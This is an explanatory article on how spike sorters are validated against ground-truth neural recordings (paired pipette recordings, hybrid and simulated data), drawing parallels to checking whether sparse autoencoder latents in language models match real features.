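# Testing spike sorting against ground truth, and what it teaches about validating decompositions of neural networks

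## What spike sorting does and why its output needs an outside check

Spike sorting turns the voltage recorded by an electrode among many neurons in the brain into a list of which neuron fired when. A computer program, the spike sorter, infers this list and can be wrong without any outward sign. For more than 25 years, neuroscientists have therefore tested sorters on recordings where they knew the right answer from another source. People who study artificial neural networks now have a related problem. They use methods such as sparse autoencoders to split a network's internal activity into components, and they want to know which components correspond to something the network uses.

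### Why one electrode records many neurons

The inside of a resting neuron sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When the neuron fires an action potential, that voltage becomes positive in about a millisecond and then recovers, according to the review *From End to End* (Bod, Rokai and colleagues, 2022). The currents that cross the membrane during an action potential also change the voltage in the fluid outside, and an electrode there records a brief deflection, the spike. The review *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* reports that spikes measure tens to hundreds of microvolts and last under two milliseconds. "Spike" commonly refers to both the deflection and the action potential that causes it.

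An experimenter who wants certainty about one neuron can put an electrode inside it or against its membrane, but this works for only a few neurons at a time. Probes that sit between the cells reach hundreds, at the price of mixing them together. The voltage at such a probe is a sum over all the membrane currents around it:

φ(r, t) = (1 / 4πσ) · Σₙ Iₙ(t) / |r − rₙ|

Here φ is the voltage at the electrode's position r, Iₙ is the nth membrane current, rₙ is the place where that current crosses the membrane, and σ is the conductivity of the tissue. Lindén, Hagen and colleagues (2014) based *LFPy*, a program that simulates extracellular recordings, on this formula. The formula has no distance cutoff, so every nearby neuron contributes to the voltage. The contributions add, so if two cells fire in the same millisecond, the electrode records the sum of their spikes. The formula assumes that brain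 tissue conducts like an ordinary resistor, which Lindén and colleagues consider a good approximation at the frequencies of neural signals. *On the validity of electric brain signal predictions* (Ness, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same additivity to compute the signals of whole populations.

How well a sorter can identify a neuron's spikes still depends heavily on the neuron's distance from the electrode tip. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* divides the area around the tip into three zones. Within about 50 micrometers, spikes are much larger than the noise, and a sorter can tell neurons apart by spike shape. Between there and about 140 micrometers, spikes are large enough to detect but too small to attribute to single cells. Farther out, spikes are too small to distinguish from the background, so much of what a sorter treats as noise consists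 of other neurons' spikes. A neuron's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the size of its spike relative to this background.

### The mixing model

The spikes of one neuron look much alike at a given electrode, because their shape depends on the cell's form and on where it lies. The average shape of one neuron's spike, over time and across all the electrodes that register it, is its template. Since voltages add, a recording is a sum of templates, each placed at the times when its neuron fired, plus noise:

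s(t) = Σⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ wⱼ(t − tᵢⱼ) + e(t)

In this equation s(t) is the set of voltages on all electrodes at time t, wⱼ is the template of neuron j, tᵢⱼ is the time of that neuron's ith spike, aᵢⱼ is an amplitude close to 1, and e(t) is the noise. *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* (Yger, Spampinato and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly richer version with a second waveform for each neuron, which lets its spikes vary in shape as well as size. *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* (Pillow, Shlens and colleagues, 2013) drops the amplitude, so in each time bin a neuron either spikes or does not. It describes the signal as a "sparse linear superposition". It is sparse because each neuron spikes in few of the bins. For example, a neuron that fires 40 times a second, in a recording with 20,000 samples a second, has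 a spike in one bin out of 500.

The experiment measures only s(t). The sorter has to estimate everything on the right-hand side, including the number of neurons. It outputs a set of units, each made up of the spikes it assigns to one putative neuron. A given unit may not correspond to a real neuron.

### From voltage to units

*Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* finds that almost all modern sorters go through the same five steps (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026).

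Spike sorting starts by filtering the raw voltage to remove slow waves, which mostly reflect the input that neurons receive. A typical filter keeps only frequencies between about 300 and 3,000 hertz. However, Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, point out that some common filters distort the shape of spikes and can make electrical artifacts look like real spikes.

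Next the sorter detects candidate spikes, usually as moments when the voltage crosses a threshold of three to five times the noise level. The standard deviation of the signal is a poor measure of the noise because large or frequent spikes inflate it, which raises the threshold. Rey and colleagues recommend the median of the absolute voltage divided by 0.6745, which gives the standard deviation for Gaussian noise and changes little when a few spikes are present. Any threshold still produces some errors. If pure Gaussian noise goes through the filter above, it crosses a threshold of four standard deviations about a thousand times in half an hour, and the sorter passes all of those crossings on to the next step.

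That step is feature extraction. The sorter cuts out a snippet of about two milliseconds around each event. At 30,000 samples a second, each snippet has 60 numbers per electrode, which is too many for reliable grouping. Most sorters therefore compress them to about five with principal component analysis or a similar method, which keeps the directions in which the snippets vary most. These features are measurements of spike shape and are unrelated to the features of artificial networks discussed below. Each event is now a point in a fairly low-dimensional space.

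A clustering algorithm then finds dense clouds among the points. The sorter treats each cloud as a presumed neuron and averages its snippets to make a template. Older sorters stopped here, but when two spikes overlap, the resulting snippet resembles neither spike, and its point lands far from both clouds.

The last step, template matching, deals with this by going back to the filtered voltage. The program finds the template and time that fit best, subtracts that template, and repeats the search on what remains until nothing fits well enough. This way, it can extract two overlapping spikes one after the other. Because the final spike times come from this step, the clustering can get the edges of its clouds wrong as long as it finds their centers, as Yger and colleagues note.

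Most sorters also clean up their output afterwards, using the refractory period, the one to three milliseconds after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. Yger and colleagues merge two units when their templates look alike and their combined spikes do not violate this period. Conversely, a unit with many spikes too close together must contain more than one neuron. Rey and colleagues stress that the absence of such violations proves little. If a sorter lumps together two unrelated neurons that each fire once every two seconds, half an hour of recording produces a unit of 1,800 spikes, with on average only about two pairs within two milliseconds of each other.

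This method assumes that templates stay constant, but they often change because the probe moves relative to the brain (drift). When a neuron's position relative to the electrodes changes, the spike shape they record changes too. Current sorters estimate this motion and try to correct for it, but Garcia and colleagues still find that drift is the major bottleneck in all of them.

### How a decomposition can be wrong

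Some errors concern single spikes and others whole units:

- Missed spikes are firings of a neuron that are absent from its unit, often because they were small or overlapped with something else.
- False spikes are events in a unit that its neuron did not produce. They may be noise or the spikes of another cell.
- A merge puts the spikes of two or more neurons into one unit.
- A split divides one neuron's spikes among several units. Drift can cause this, and so can bursts, in which a neuron fires several times in quick succession with shrinking amplitude.
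- A missed neuron is one near the probe for which the sorter returns no unit at all.
- A spurious unit corresponds to no real neuron.

Missed neurons may be the most common of these. Rey and colleagues estimate that about a hundred neurons lie within 50 micrometers of an electrode tip, where their spikes should be separable, yet experimenters usually report fewer than ten per electrode. Many of the others may be silent, the probe may have damaged some, and sorters certainly overlook some. Examining the sorted units more closely can't show how many neurons are missing for each reason.

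A bad decomposition can still fit the data well, as a constructed example shows. Suppose two neurons, A and B, lie near an electrode. A fires 1,000 times and B fires 800 times, including 200 times when both fire at exactly the same moment. A sorter that relies on clustering reports three neurons because it finds three clusters: 800 spikes shaped like A's template, 600 shaped like B's, and 200 shaped like the sum of the two.

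This answer reconstructs the voltage exactly as well as the true one, sample by sample, because the third template equals A's plus B's. Both leave only noise after subtraction. The wrong answer also uses 1,600 spikes where the true one uses 1,800, so a simple preference for fewer spikes would favor it. All three units have a consistent shape, and none breaks the refractory period, since the spikes in each unit are a subset of some real neuron's spikes. But one of the three neurons does not exist, A has lost a fifth of its spikes and B a quarter, and anyone who used the result to test whether A and B fire together would conclude that they never do.

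Real spikes overlap with varying small delays, but the error still occurs. Pillow and colleagues describe how clustering either assigns synchronous spikes to a neuron that doesn't exist or discards them as outliers. They found the effect in many pairs of neighboring cells in recordings from primate retina. One cell's firing rate rose around the other's spikes, as expected of cells that tend to fire together, but dropped sharply within about a millisecond of them. This drop was useful internal evidence of a sorting error, even without knowing the right answer, because they already had reason to expect synchrony in those cells. More often, Rey and colleagues write, the user has to judge whether to merge two units or distrust one.

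Researchers therefore need ground truth, meaning spike times known independently of the sorter. They get it from three kinds of recording. In a paired recording, an experimenter measures one neuron with a separate electrode, inside or against the cell, while the extracellular probe records that neuron and its neighbors. A hybrid recording is a real recording to which researchers have added spikes at times they chose. In a simulated recording, a model generates the entire signal, so researchers know when every neuron spiked.

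### The matching problem in artificial networks

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer represents the current token as a long vector of numbers called activations. Many researchers suppose that the model encodes properties of the text, such as whether it is legal prose, as directions in the space of these vectors, called features. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can have many more features than its vectors have entries because only a few features are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ, where x is the activation vector, the fⱼ are the feature directions, and the coefficients aⱼ are mostly zero and never negative. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply the same idea to both brains and artificial networks.

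A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo the mixing. Its encoder computes a list of values zⱼ from x and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + b, where the dⱼ are learned directions and b is a constant offset. Each component j, with its direction and value, is called a latent. The standard version is trained to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|. The first term favors close reconstruction, the second favors having few active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. The objective doesn't include the true directions fⱼ, because nobody knows them, but researchers hope the dⱼ will line up with them anyway. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 32 for every entry of the activation vector.

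The dⱼ are like the templates in the mixing model for voltages, and the zⱼ are like the spikes and their amplitudes. But a template extends over time, while an SAE usually treats each activation vector separately. More importantly, a neuron is a cell that a second electrode can record from directly, whereas a feature is so far a hypothesis about how a network stores information. Still, in both fields a method returns components whether or not they correspond to anything, and a good reconstruction is only limited evidence that they do. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

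Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had randomized. The latents often scored about as well as those from the trained model, both on reconstruction and on how well another language model could explain when they were active. Latents from a random network cannot reflect anything it learned, but they can still be meaningful, because the network passes on some of the structure of its input, such as which word is present. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) found more of a difference. On Pythia-1B, SAEs from the trained network clearly beat those from a random one on most measures that use labeled concepts, though only slightly on automated interpretability. Some of that gap was already in the activations, since a simple classifier that read them without an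 SAE reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

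## Recording the same neuron twice

Paired recordings are the most direct way to check a spike sorter. A second electrode, usually a glass pipette, records when one neuron fired. The sorter uses only the probe's voltage, and the experimenter then compares the sorter's units with the true spike times.

*Simultaneous paired intracellular and tetrode recordings* (Wehr, Pezaris and Sahani, 1999) applied this method to tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires, to evaluate sorting algorithms. *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation* (Harris, Henze and colleagues, 2000) measured the errors that nine people and a computer program made when sorting the same tetrode data.

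### How to get the true spike times

The probe usually goes into the brain first. In *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016) then lowered a pipette with a tip one to four micrometers wide through a second opening. They could not see the neurons, so they sent small voltage steps through the pipette 20 times a second and watched for the rise in resistance that occurs when the tip comes up against a cell membrane. If spikes appeared too, they released the pressure in the pipette and applied slight suction to attach the tip to the cell.

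The two recordings must also be aligned in time. Neto and colleagues fed both signals into one acquisition board. For some recordings in *Automated in vivo patch-clamp evaluation of extracellular multielectrode array spike recording capability* (2018), Allen, Moore-Kochlacs and colleagues used separate systems and sent the same 25-hertz square wave to both, so they could correct for any difference in clock speed.

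A threshold on the pipette signal then gives the true spike times, which don't line up exactly with the spikes on the probe. Harris and colleagues found that the delay between the two peaks varied by as much as a millisecond from cell to cell, depending on whether the pipette had entered the cell body or one of its branches. The delay stayed constant within a recording, so they shifted the pipette times by the delay and accepted a match only if the two times were then within 0.25 milliseconds of each other.

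A tight tolerance reduces the number of chance matches. If unrelated spikes arrive 20 times a second, about 1% of the true spikes will have one within 0.25 milliseconds. With the one-millisecond tolerance that Allen and colleagues used, about 4% will.

Experimenters check that the probe records the cell at all by cutting out the probe's voltage around each pipette spike and averaging the pieces. Averaging reduces unrelated activity by a factor of the square root of the number of spikes, so 10 microvolts of noise falls to half a microvolt after 400 spikes. The average often reveals a neuron whose single spikes are far too small for any sorter to find.

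### Inside the cell or against it

Harris and colleagues pierced the membrane with the pipette. An electrode inside the cell measures the full voltage change of the action potential, which leaves little doubt about when the cell fired. It also lets the experimenter inject current to make a quiet cell fire, or fire in a chosen pattern.

Whole-cell recording has the same advantages. The pipette forms a tight seal with the membrane, and a pulse of suction then breaks the patch under the tip. Allen and colleagues could usually detect spikes in such recordings by setting a threshold halfway between the resting voltage and the peak. But the procedure can damage the cell, and when they recorded twice at one site, they assumed that the first neuron had probably died.

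The alternative is to leave the membrane intact. In loose-patch or juxtacellular recording, the pipette only presses against the cell, while in cell-attached recording it forms a tighter seal. These methods are simpler because the experimenter doesn't have to break into the cell, and the cell keeps its contents. However, the signal is smaller and the experimenter has less control over firing. Allen and colleagues found their cell-attached recordings noisier than the whole-cell ones and needed extra filtering to pick out the spikes. In two of the 23 recordings by Neto and colleagues, the pipette picked up what looked like ordinary extracellular spikes, probably because it did not fully touch the membrane. Those spikes stood out clearly, but it is less certain that they all came from one cell.

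So the ground truth depends on a detection step, though a much easier one than spike sorting. Yger and colleagues set the threshold for the pipette spikes by hand in each recording. Their public data release, *Ground truth recordings for validation of spike sorting algorithms*, includes each threshold and a picture of the spikes it detected, so users can check the thresholds.

### Nine people sort the same spikes

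Harris and colleagues recorded from 33 hippocampal neurons in 30 anesthetized rats, using surgical methods that Henze and colleagues described in a companion paper. For the error analysis, they chose six data sets from three of the neurons because these had enough spikes for reliable statistics and covered a range of difficulty. Data sets 3 to 6 come from one cell, recorded with different spike sizes and with or without bursts.

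Each detected spike became a point with 12 coordinates, three principal components for each of the four wires. The nine operators looked at two coordinates at a time and drew polygons around the clusters of points they saw. They could also inspect the waveforms and histograms of spike timing. Most of the operators sorted at least five of the six data sets.

Harris and colleagues then computed two error rates. The false positive rate is the percentage of spikes in the operator's unit that had no matching action potential on the pipette. The false negative rate is the percentage of the neuron's action potentials that were missing from the unit. Precision is 100% minus the false positive rate, and recall is 100% minus the false negative rate. Both error rates were typically between 0 and 30%. The table below lists the false positive rate first.

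| Data set | Neuron | Spike size | Spikes | Operators (mean) | Semi-automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 50 µV | 1,952 | 10.8% / 16.7% | 8.0% / 5.9% |
| 2 | second | 76 µV | 2,462 | 9.2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 5.3% |
| 3 | third | 117 µV | 690 | 0.7% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 3.5% |
| 4 | third, bursting | 68 µV | 1,682 | 11.7% / 16.2% | 1.4% / 5.9% |
| 5 | third | 71 µV | 1,420 | 0.8% / 17.5% | 0.2% / 4.0% |
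| 6 | third | 59 µV | 1,010 | 4.4% / 21.9% | 4.3% / 7.5% |

The averages hide large differences between operators. In data set 1, one operator drew a wide boundary and got 31.2% false positives while missing only 1.9% of the neuron's spikes. Another had 3.8% false positives and missed 26.7% of the spikes. Some operators tended toward the same type of error on several data sets.

The averages also leave out the worst failures. In data set 4, one operator split the bursting cell into two units, one with the early spikes of each burst and one with the late ones, and so missed 67.3% of its spikes. Harris and colleagues excluded this split from the mean. Another operator's unit for the same cell contained 43.4% false positives, although its timing histogram looked fairly clean. The same operator failed to find the neuron in data set 6, and the mean excludes that case too.

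The semi-automatic system had error rates of 0 to 8%. Its first stage was AutoClass, a general-purpose clustering program with no built-in information about neurons. AutoClass tended to produce too many clusters. For example, it divided data set 4 into nine, three of which belonged to the bursting cell. A person then merged clusters that seemed to come from the same neuron, judging by their position, relative spike sizes and the timing between their spikes. In data set 6 the person also had to split a cluster that contained two cells.

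Harris and colleagues conclude that this system beat every operator on all six data sets, but their table shows one possible exception. In data set 3, an operator had 1.4% false positives and 1.3% false negatives, a lower total than the system's 0.0% and 3.5%. The system did much better than the operators on the other five, but it consists of a program and a person working together, and the researchers tested it on only three cells.

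### The best result the data allow

A high error rate can mean that the sorter is bad or that the spikes are inseparable. To tell these apart, Harris and colleagues trained a classifier on the true labels and measured its error rate, which they called the best ellipsoid error rate.

The classifier is a small neural network that looks for the ellipsoid in the 12-dimensional space that best separates the neuron's spikes from all others. Its inputs are the 12 coordinates and all 78 products of two coordinates (including squares), and it outputs a number close to 1 if the spike seems to belong to the neuron. A weighted sum of inputs like these defines a quadratic boundary, which here takes the form of an ellipsoid. Training minimizes a cost of the form

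C = α · FP + (1 − α) · FN

where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates and α sets how much worse a false spike is than a missed one. Each value of α gives one ellipsoid, so varying it traces out a curve of the best available compromises. To keep the classifier from simply memorizing the spikes, Harris and colleagues trained it on the even-numbered ones and tested it on the odd-numbered ones, and then the reverse.

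A real sorter has no labels, so its results should rarely beat this curve. All the operators did worse than the curve for the full set of coordinates, and about as well as the best ellipsoid that used only one measurement per wire, even though they could use all three components. The semi-automatic system came close to the full curve on all six data sets.

The operators fell short because they could view only two dimensions at a time. Harris and colleagues examined where one operator's errors lay in the first neuron's cloud. In the view the operator used, the false positives lay inside the cloud and the missed spikes lay farther out, so any change to the boundary would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. But when all 12 dimensions were considered together, the false positives were farther from the center than the missed spikes, so a better boundary could have reduced both.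 The same was true in 46 of the 48 sorting sessions.

The curve is only an estimate of the limit. If a neuron's cloud touches several others, the ideal boundary consists of several curved surfaces, and a good sorter could do better than any single ellipsoid. The curve also depends on the measurements used. It was much worse when Harris and colleagues used only the height of the spikes or only the first principal component. Even the best single wire typically gave about twice the error of the whole four-wire tetrode.

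Supervised classifiers can play a similar role in research on artificial networks. For example, the classifier applied to Pythia-1B's activations without an SAE gives an idea of how much information about the labeled concepts those activations contain.

### What made the spikes hard to separate

Some errors arose because a neuron near the second one had spikes with almost the same relative size on all four wires, so the two neurons' clouds overlapped in the first principal component. The second component separated them because the neighbor's spikes began with a larger positive bump and ended with a smaller one.

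Bursts also make spikes harder to sort. Harris and colleagues made the third neuron burst by injecting current for 40 milliseconds at a time. Its spikes shrank on all four wires during each burst, which stretched its cloud and brought it closer to those of other cells. Allen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in mouse cortex. The neuron with the largest spikes averaged 267 microvolts, but only 135 within bursts. They counted a spike as part of a burst if it followed another within 20 milliseconds. About 27% of the burst spikes were less than six times the noise level, compared with 1% of the others. A sorter with a high detection threshold would miss those spikes before it began grouping.

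Error rates were highest when many neurons fired together. The hippocampus produces brief population bursts called sharp waves, accompanied by a fast oscillation called a ripple. During ripples in data set 1, the operators' false positive and false negative rates rose to as much as 50%. The best ellipsoid's error rates also rose, and their sum could exceed 20–30%, so human error explained only part of the problem.

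The average shape of the neuron's spikes was nearly the same during ripples as at other times, but their variability doubled. Harris and colleagues therefore attribute the sorting errors more to overlapping spikes from other neurons than to the ripple. They suspect that the many nearby neurons that are silent nearly all the time also contribute. When such a neuron fires during a sharp wave, it produces too few spikes to form its own cloud, and the sorter may add them to another neuron's unit.

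These errors are a serious problem for studying how neurons work together, because they are most common when neurons fire together. Harris and colleagues expected many more false positives in the neocortex, where neighboring cells often respond to the same input. The problem persists with automated sorting. Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) found in *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth* that missed spikes in awake mice were concentrated where bursts coincided with overlaps.

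### Later data sets and their yield

Modern probes have hundreds of electrodes, so data from four wires provide little evidence of how well sorters work on recordings from these probes. New paired recordings accumulated slowly because the experimenter has to bring two devices within about 100 micrometers of each other, deep in the brain, without seeing either one.

Neto and colleagues built a rig to make this easier. They aligned two motorized manipulators with a gauge that machinists use to set up milling machines, measured the remaining error at 15 positions, and corrected for it in software. This cut the average error in air from about 76 to 10.5 micrometers. They got at least one paired neuron every time they inserted the pipette, and once got six along a single track.

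The same laboratory adapted the rig to Neuropixels, a probe with 384 recording channels, and released recordings of 43 neurons in 2018. Only 21 showed a clear spike when the team averaged the probe's voltage. A simple threshold on the nearest channel caught more than half of the spikes for only nine neurons. Fourteen neurons produced little or no signal even though they seemed to be within 50 micrometers of the probe, where spikes should be easy to separate. The probe may have bent during insertion, which would make some of those distances wrong. The team set aside the sessions where this seemed likely and the neurons with too few spikes, which left seven unexplained cases. Firing rate did not account for the missing signals.

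Allen and colleagues automated the search with a robot. Their pipette gave off voltage pulses, which the probe's electrodes picked up. The pulses weaken with distance in the same way as the voltage from a membrane current, so a computer could use a model of this decline to estimate the position of the tip and stop it before it hit the probe. Before they had this model, the pipette hit the probe 13 times while they made 35 successful recordings. Afterwards it hit the probe once in 27 attempts, and that collision happened before they had begun to consult the model during the approach.

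They analyzed the 12 recordings with the largest spikes, and even these varied greatly in difficulty. Eight of the neurons had at most 5% of their non-burst spikes between two and six times the noise level, the range in which most sorters set their detection threshold. Another neuron had 64% of its non-burst spikes in that range. It fired 4,640 times, and the best-placed electrode registered about 37,000 other deflections of similar size or larger, compared with only 11 for another neuron.

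Yger and colleagues recorded from mouse retinas in a dish, laid on a flat array of 252 electrodes. Sorting is often too easy in brain slices and cell cultures because only one or two cells fire, but a retina has many active cells. They chose a mouse strain with degenerated photoreceptors so that the pipette could get through that layer more easily.

Yger and colleagues also compared their sorter with a best ellipsoid for each neuron, taking the mean of the false positive and false negative rates as the error. For neurons with large spikes, the error averaged 4.8% for the sorter and 2.7% for the ellipsoid. For those with smaller spikes, it averaged 15.2% and 11.1%. These averages cover 59 cases, far more than the number of cells, evidently because they include copies of the recordings with half or three quarters of the electrodes removed.

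Yger and colleagues point out that the ellipsoid is not an upper limit on the performance of a sorter like theirs. Template matching can recover overlapping spikes, which fall outside any ellipsoid. Bursts and drift also distort the cloud. A sorter that performs as well as the ellipsoid may therefore still have room to improve.

They ran the same comparison on the recordings by Neto and colleagues. Only two neurons had spikes large enough to sort well, and even for those the sorter's error rate was 14.8%, against 13.9% for the ellipsoidal classifier. For the other neurons, the error rates were 67.8% and 64.0%. The sorter did almost as well as the classifier on these neurons, but both made too many errors to be useful for studying them.

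| Recordings | Tissue | Electrodes | Neurons or recordings | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | rat hippocampus | 4 | 33 neurons | 3 chosen for error analysis |
| Neto and colleagues | rat cortex | 32 or 128 | 23 neurons within 200 µm | 2 with spikes large enough to sort well |
| Neuropixels, 2018 | rat cortex | 384 | 43 neurons | 21 visible in the average, 9 with most spikes above threshold |
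| Allen and colleagues | mouse visual cortex | 64 to 256 | 51 recordings | 29 above 15 µV, 12 above 50 µV |
| Yger and colleagues | mouse retina in a dish | 252 | 16 or 18 neurons (the paper gives both) | most with low error |

### The limits of one known neuron

According to *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (2026), real ground truth still consists of a few hard-won data sets with no more than a few dozen neurons.

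The recordings are also short. Those of Yger and colleagues last five minutes at most, and those of Allen and colleagues about seven and a half, so drift has less time to develop than in experiments that run for hours. Some neurons fire too rarely for a precise score. One of the 12 that Allen and colleagues analyzed fired 78 times. If a sorter finds 95% of those spikes, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, and more if missed spikes come in groups, as they do in bursts. For their most active neuron, with 8,748 spikes, it is about 0.2 points. But more spikes from one cell don't show how well a sorter would do on other cells, and the differences between cells are large.

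The known neurons are also not a representative sample. Experimenters can use only cells that fire and survive the pipette, and cells with small spikes tend to drop out of the analysis. Most of the Neuropixels cells came from a single layer of the cortex. The pipette can also change a cell's behavior. In the Neuropixels experiments, it contained a potassium-rich solution that made silent cells more likely to fire, which artificially raised firing rates near its tip.

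Most of the animals were also under anesthesia. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (2020) included 29 paired recordings from awake mice, made with a pipette glued to the probe. Such data remain scarce. Saccomano and colleagues conclude from their own recordings that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate how well sorters work in the awake brain.

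The most basic limit of a paired recording is that it usually reveals the spikes of only one neuron. In *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting*, Ardelean and Portase (2025) tested clustering methods on two of the Neuropixels recordings. They knew when one neuron in each recording had fired, but not how many neurons the probe had picked up. If a sorter returns 200 units from such a recording, the pipette recording can show that one of them is accurate, or that some of its spikes were assigned to a few other units. Each remaining unit could be a real neuron, a merge of several, or no neuron at all, so we can't tell how many units are spurious or how many neurons the sorter missed.

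## Adding known spikes to real recordings, and simulating whole recordings

Hybrid and simulated recordings can provide many more neurons with known spike times than paired recordings can. A hybrid recording keeps the noise, drift and neighboring cells of a real experiment, but researchers know the times of only the spikes they added. In a simulation, they know every spike time but have to decide what the spikes and the noise look like.

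### How to build a hybrid recording

1. Sort a real recording and choose a well-isolated unit, the donor.
2. Average the voltage around the donor's spikes on all nearby electrodes to get its template.
3. Rescale the template, move it to other electrodes, or both.
4. Choose spike times that respect the refractory period.
5. Add the template to a second recording, the host, at each of those times. The host can also be the recording that the donor came from.
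6. Run the sorter on the result.
7. Find the unit that best matches the added spikes and score it against the chosen times.

The sorter receives the voltage

h(t) = s(t) + c Σᵢ w(t − tᵢ)

where s(t) is the host recording, w is the template at its new position, c is the scaling factor and the tᵢ are the chosen times. Simple addition is realistic because the voltages of real neurons also add.

In an invented example, a template has a peak of 120 microvolts and the host recording has 10 microvolts of noise. Scaling the template by 0.6 gives a peak of 72 microvolts and an SNR of 7.2. At 5 spikes a second for 600 seconds, the experimenter adds about 3,000 spikes. If a neighboring cell in the host fires independently 20 times a second, the chance that it fires within 1 millisecond before or after a given added spike is 1 − e^(−20 × 0.002), or 3.9%. About 118 of the added spikes therefore overlap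 with one of its spikes. With ten such neighbors, about 989 of the added spikes overlap with a spike from at least one of them.

Suppose the matching unit contains 2,850 of the added spikes and 350 other events. Recall is then 95% and precision is 89%. The 350 events must be errors, because the added neuron fired only at the chosen times. But we can't tell from those times whether each event is noise or a spike from a real neuron in the host recording.

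### Four versions of the method

Kadir, Goodman and Harris (2018, first posted in 2013) used hybrid data in *High-dimensional cluster analysis with the Masked EM Algorithm* because they had no paired recordings from probes with many electrodes. They took the average spike of one neuron from a recording in rat cortex and added it to a recording from a different brain, made with the same 32-electrode design. They then compared their sorter with a classifier trained on the true labels, much as Harris and colleagues had done with ellipsoids. The known spikes also helped them diagnose why an older clustering algorithm did badly when it used all 96 measurements per spike. When they gave it only the nine that were informative about the added neuron, it performed nearly as well as a classifier given the same nine.

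SHYBRID, a graphical program for making hybrid data, uses a single recording. The user sorts it first, and the program then moves some of the resulting units to other electrodes. It moves them because the first sorting contains errors. If that sorting found 900 of a neuron's 1,000 spikes and was treated as the truth with the units left in place, a better sorter that found all 1,000 would appear to have made 100 false detections. Moving the 900 spikes to other electrodes leaves the 100 missed ones behind, so they no longer affect the score.

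Mistakes in the first sorting can still make the added spikes less realistic. If the donor unit combined spikes from two neurons, its template is an average that neither neuron produces. The times of the added spikes are correct regardless, because the experimenter chose them.

Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, used hybrid data to test their sorter, Kilosort4, against ten others. They chose three Neuropixels recordings with very little drift and sorted them with Kilosort4. From each, they picked 100 units at random among those with few signs of contamination by other cells, and added each unit's average spike back into the same recording, eight electrodes (80 micrometers) higher or lower. Since the electrode layout repeats every 40 micrometers, the average spike fits the new electrodes without interpolation. The added neurons fired about twice a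 second on average, and their rate rose and fell with the activity of nearby neurons in the original recording.

The pipeline in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, from the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, takes its templates from a library instead. For Neuropixels 1.0 probes, the library has 2,183 templates from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups. For Neuropixels 2.0, the pipeline uses 5,694 templates from a much denser probe and interpolates them to the coarser electrode layout. It rescales each template to between 50 and 200 microvolts and makes each added neuron fire 15 times a second on average. It also moves the added spikes along the probe to match the drift it estimates in the host recording.

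| Version | Source of templates | Host | Known neurons per hybrid recording | Spike times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadir and colleagues | a neuron in another brain | rat cortex, 32 electrodes | 1 | chosen by the researchers |
| SHYBRID | units from a first sorting of the host | the user's own recording | as many as the user moves | from the first sorting |
| Pachitariu and colleagues | Kilosort4 units from the host | three Neuropixels recordings with low drift | 100 | random, with a rate that follows nearby activity |
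| Allen Institute pipeline | library from other recordings | 96 Neuropixels recordings, drift included | 10 | random, with a constant average rate |

The Allen Institute team adds only a few neurons at a time because too many would change the properties of the host recording. To get enough known neurons, they made five random versions of each host, which gave 1,800 known neurons for Neuropixels 1.0 and 3,000 for Neuropixels 2.0. One comparison of two sorters on the Neuropixels 1.0 data took 14 hours on many machines at once, and the team estimates that a single workstation would have needed 870 hours.

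### Only neurons that someone already found

Every donor is a neuron that a sorter has already isolated. Pachitariu and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid data "depend on finding the neurons in the first place". In their own test, all the donors were cells that Kilosort4 had found, and Kilosort4 got the best scores. The times of the added spikes were new, so Kilosort4 wasn't graded against its own output. But it probably had an advantage, because all the test spikes had shapes that it had already separated from their surroundings.

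A library of templates from many recordings reduces this problem but does not remove it. The International Brain Laboratory sorted its recordings with pyKilosort, another program in the Kilosort family, so its templates may leave out the kinds of neurons that these programs tend to miss.

Shrinking a template makes the test harder, but it doesn't reproduce a real neuron that is hard to sort. When a real spike is small because the cell is far away, it also spreads more evenly across the electrodes, because their distances from the cell are more similar. Multiplying a nearby neuron's template by 0.6 leaves its spread unchanged.

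A hybrid neuron can still be hard to sort if it resembles a neuron in the host recording. For *Consensus-Based Sorting of Neuronal Spike Waveforms* (2016), Fournier, Mueller and colleagues recorded from a turtle's visual cortex with two electrode arrays at once, then added the spikes of several neurons from one array to the recording from the other. Their sorter failed on two of these neurons, with false positive and false negative rates that summed to about 40%, because each had a template very similar to that of a neuron already in the host recording. A test on pure noise would not have revealed this error.

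### Shapes that never change

In the simplest hybrids, every added spike is an exact copy of the template. Real spikes vary and, as we have seen, shrink during bursts. Fournier and colleagues therefore scaled each added spike by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10%. *hybrid analysis*, a public data set with known spikes, varies the amplitude between 50% and 100% of the original to imitate a bursting neuron.

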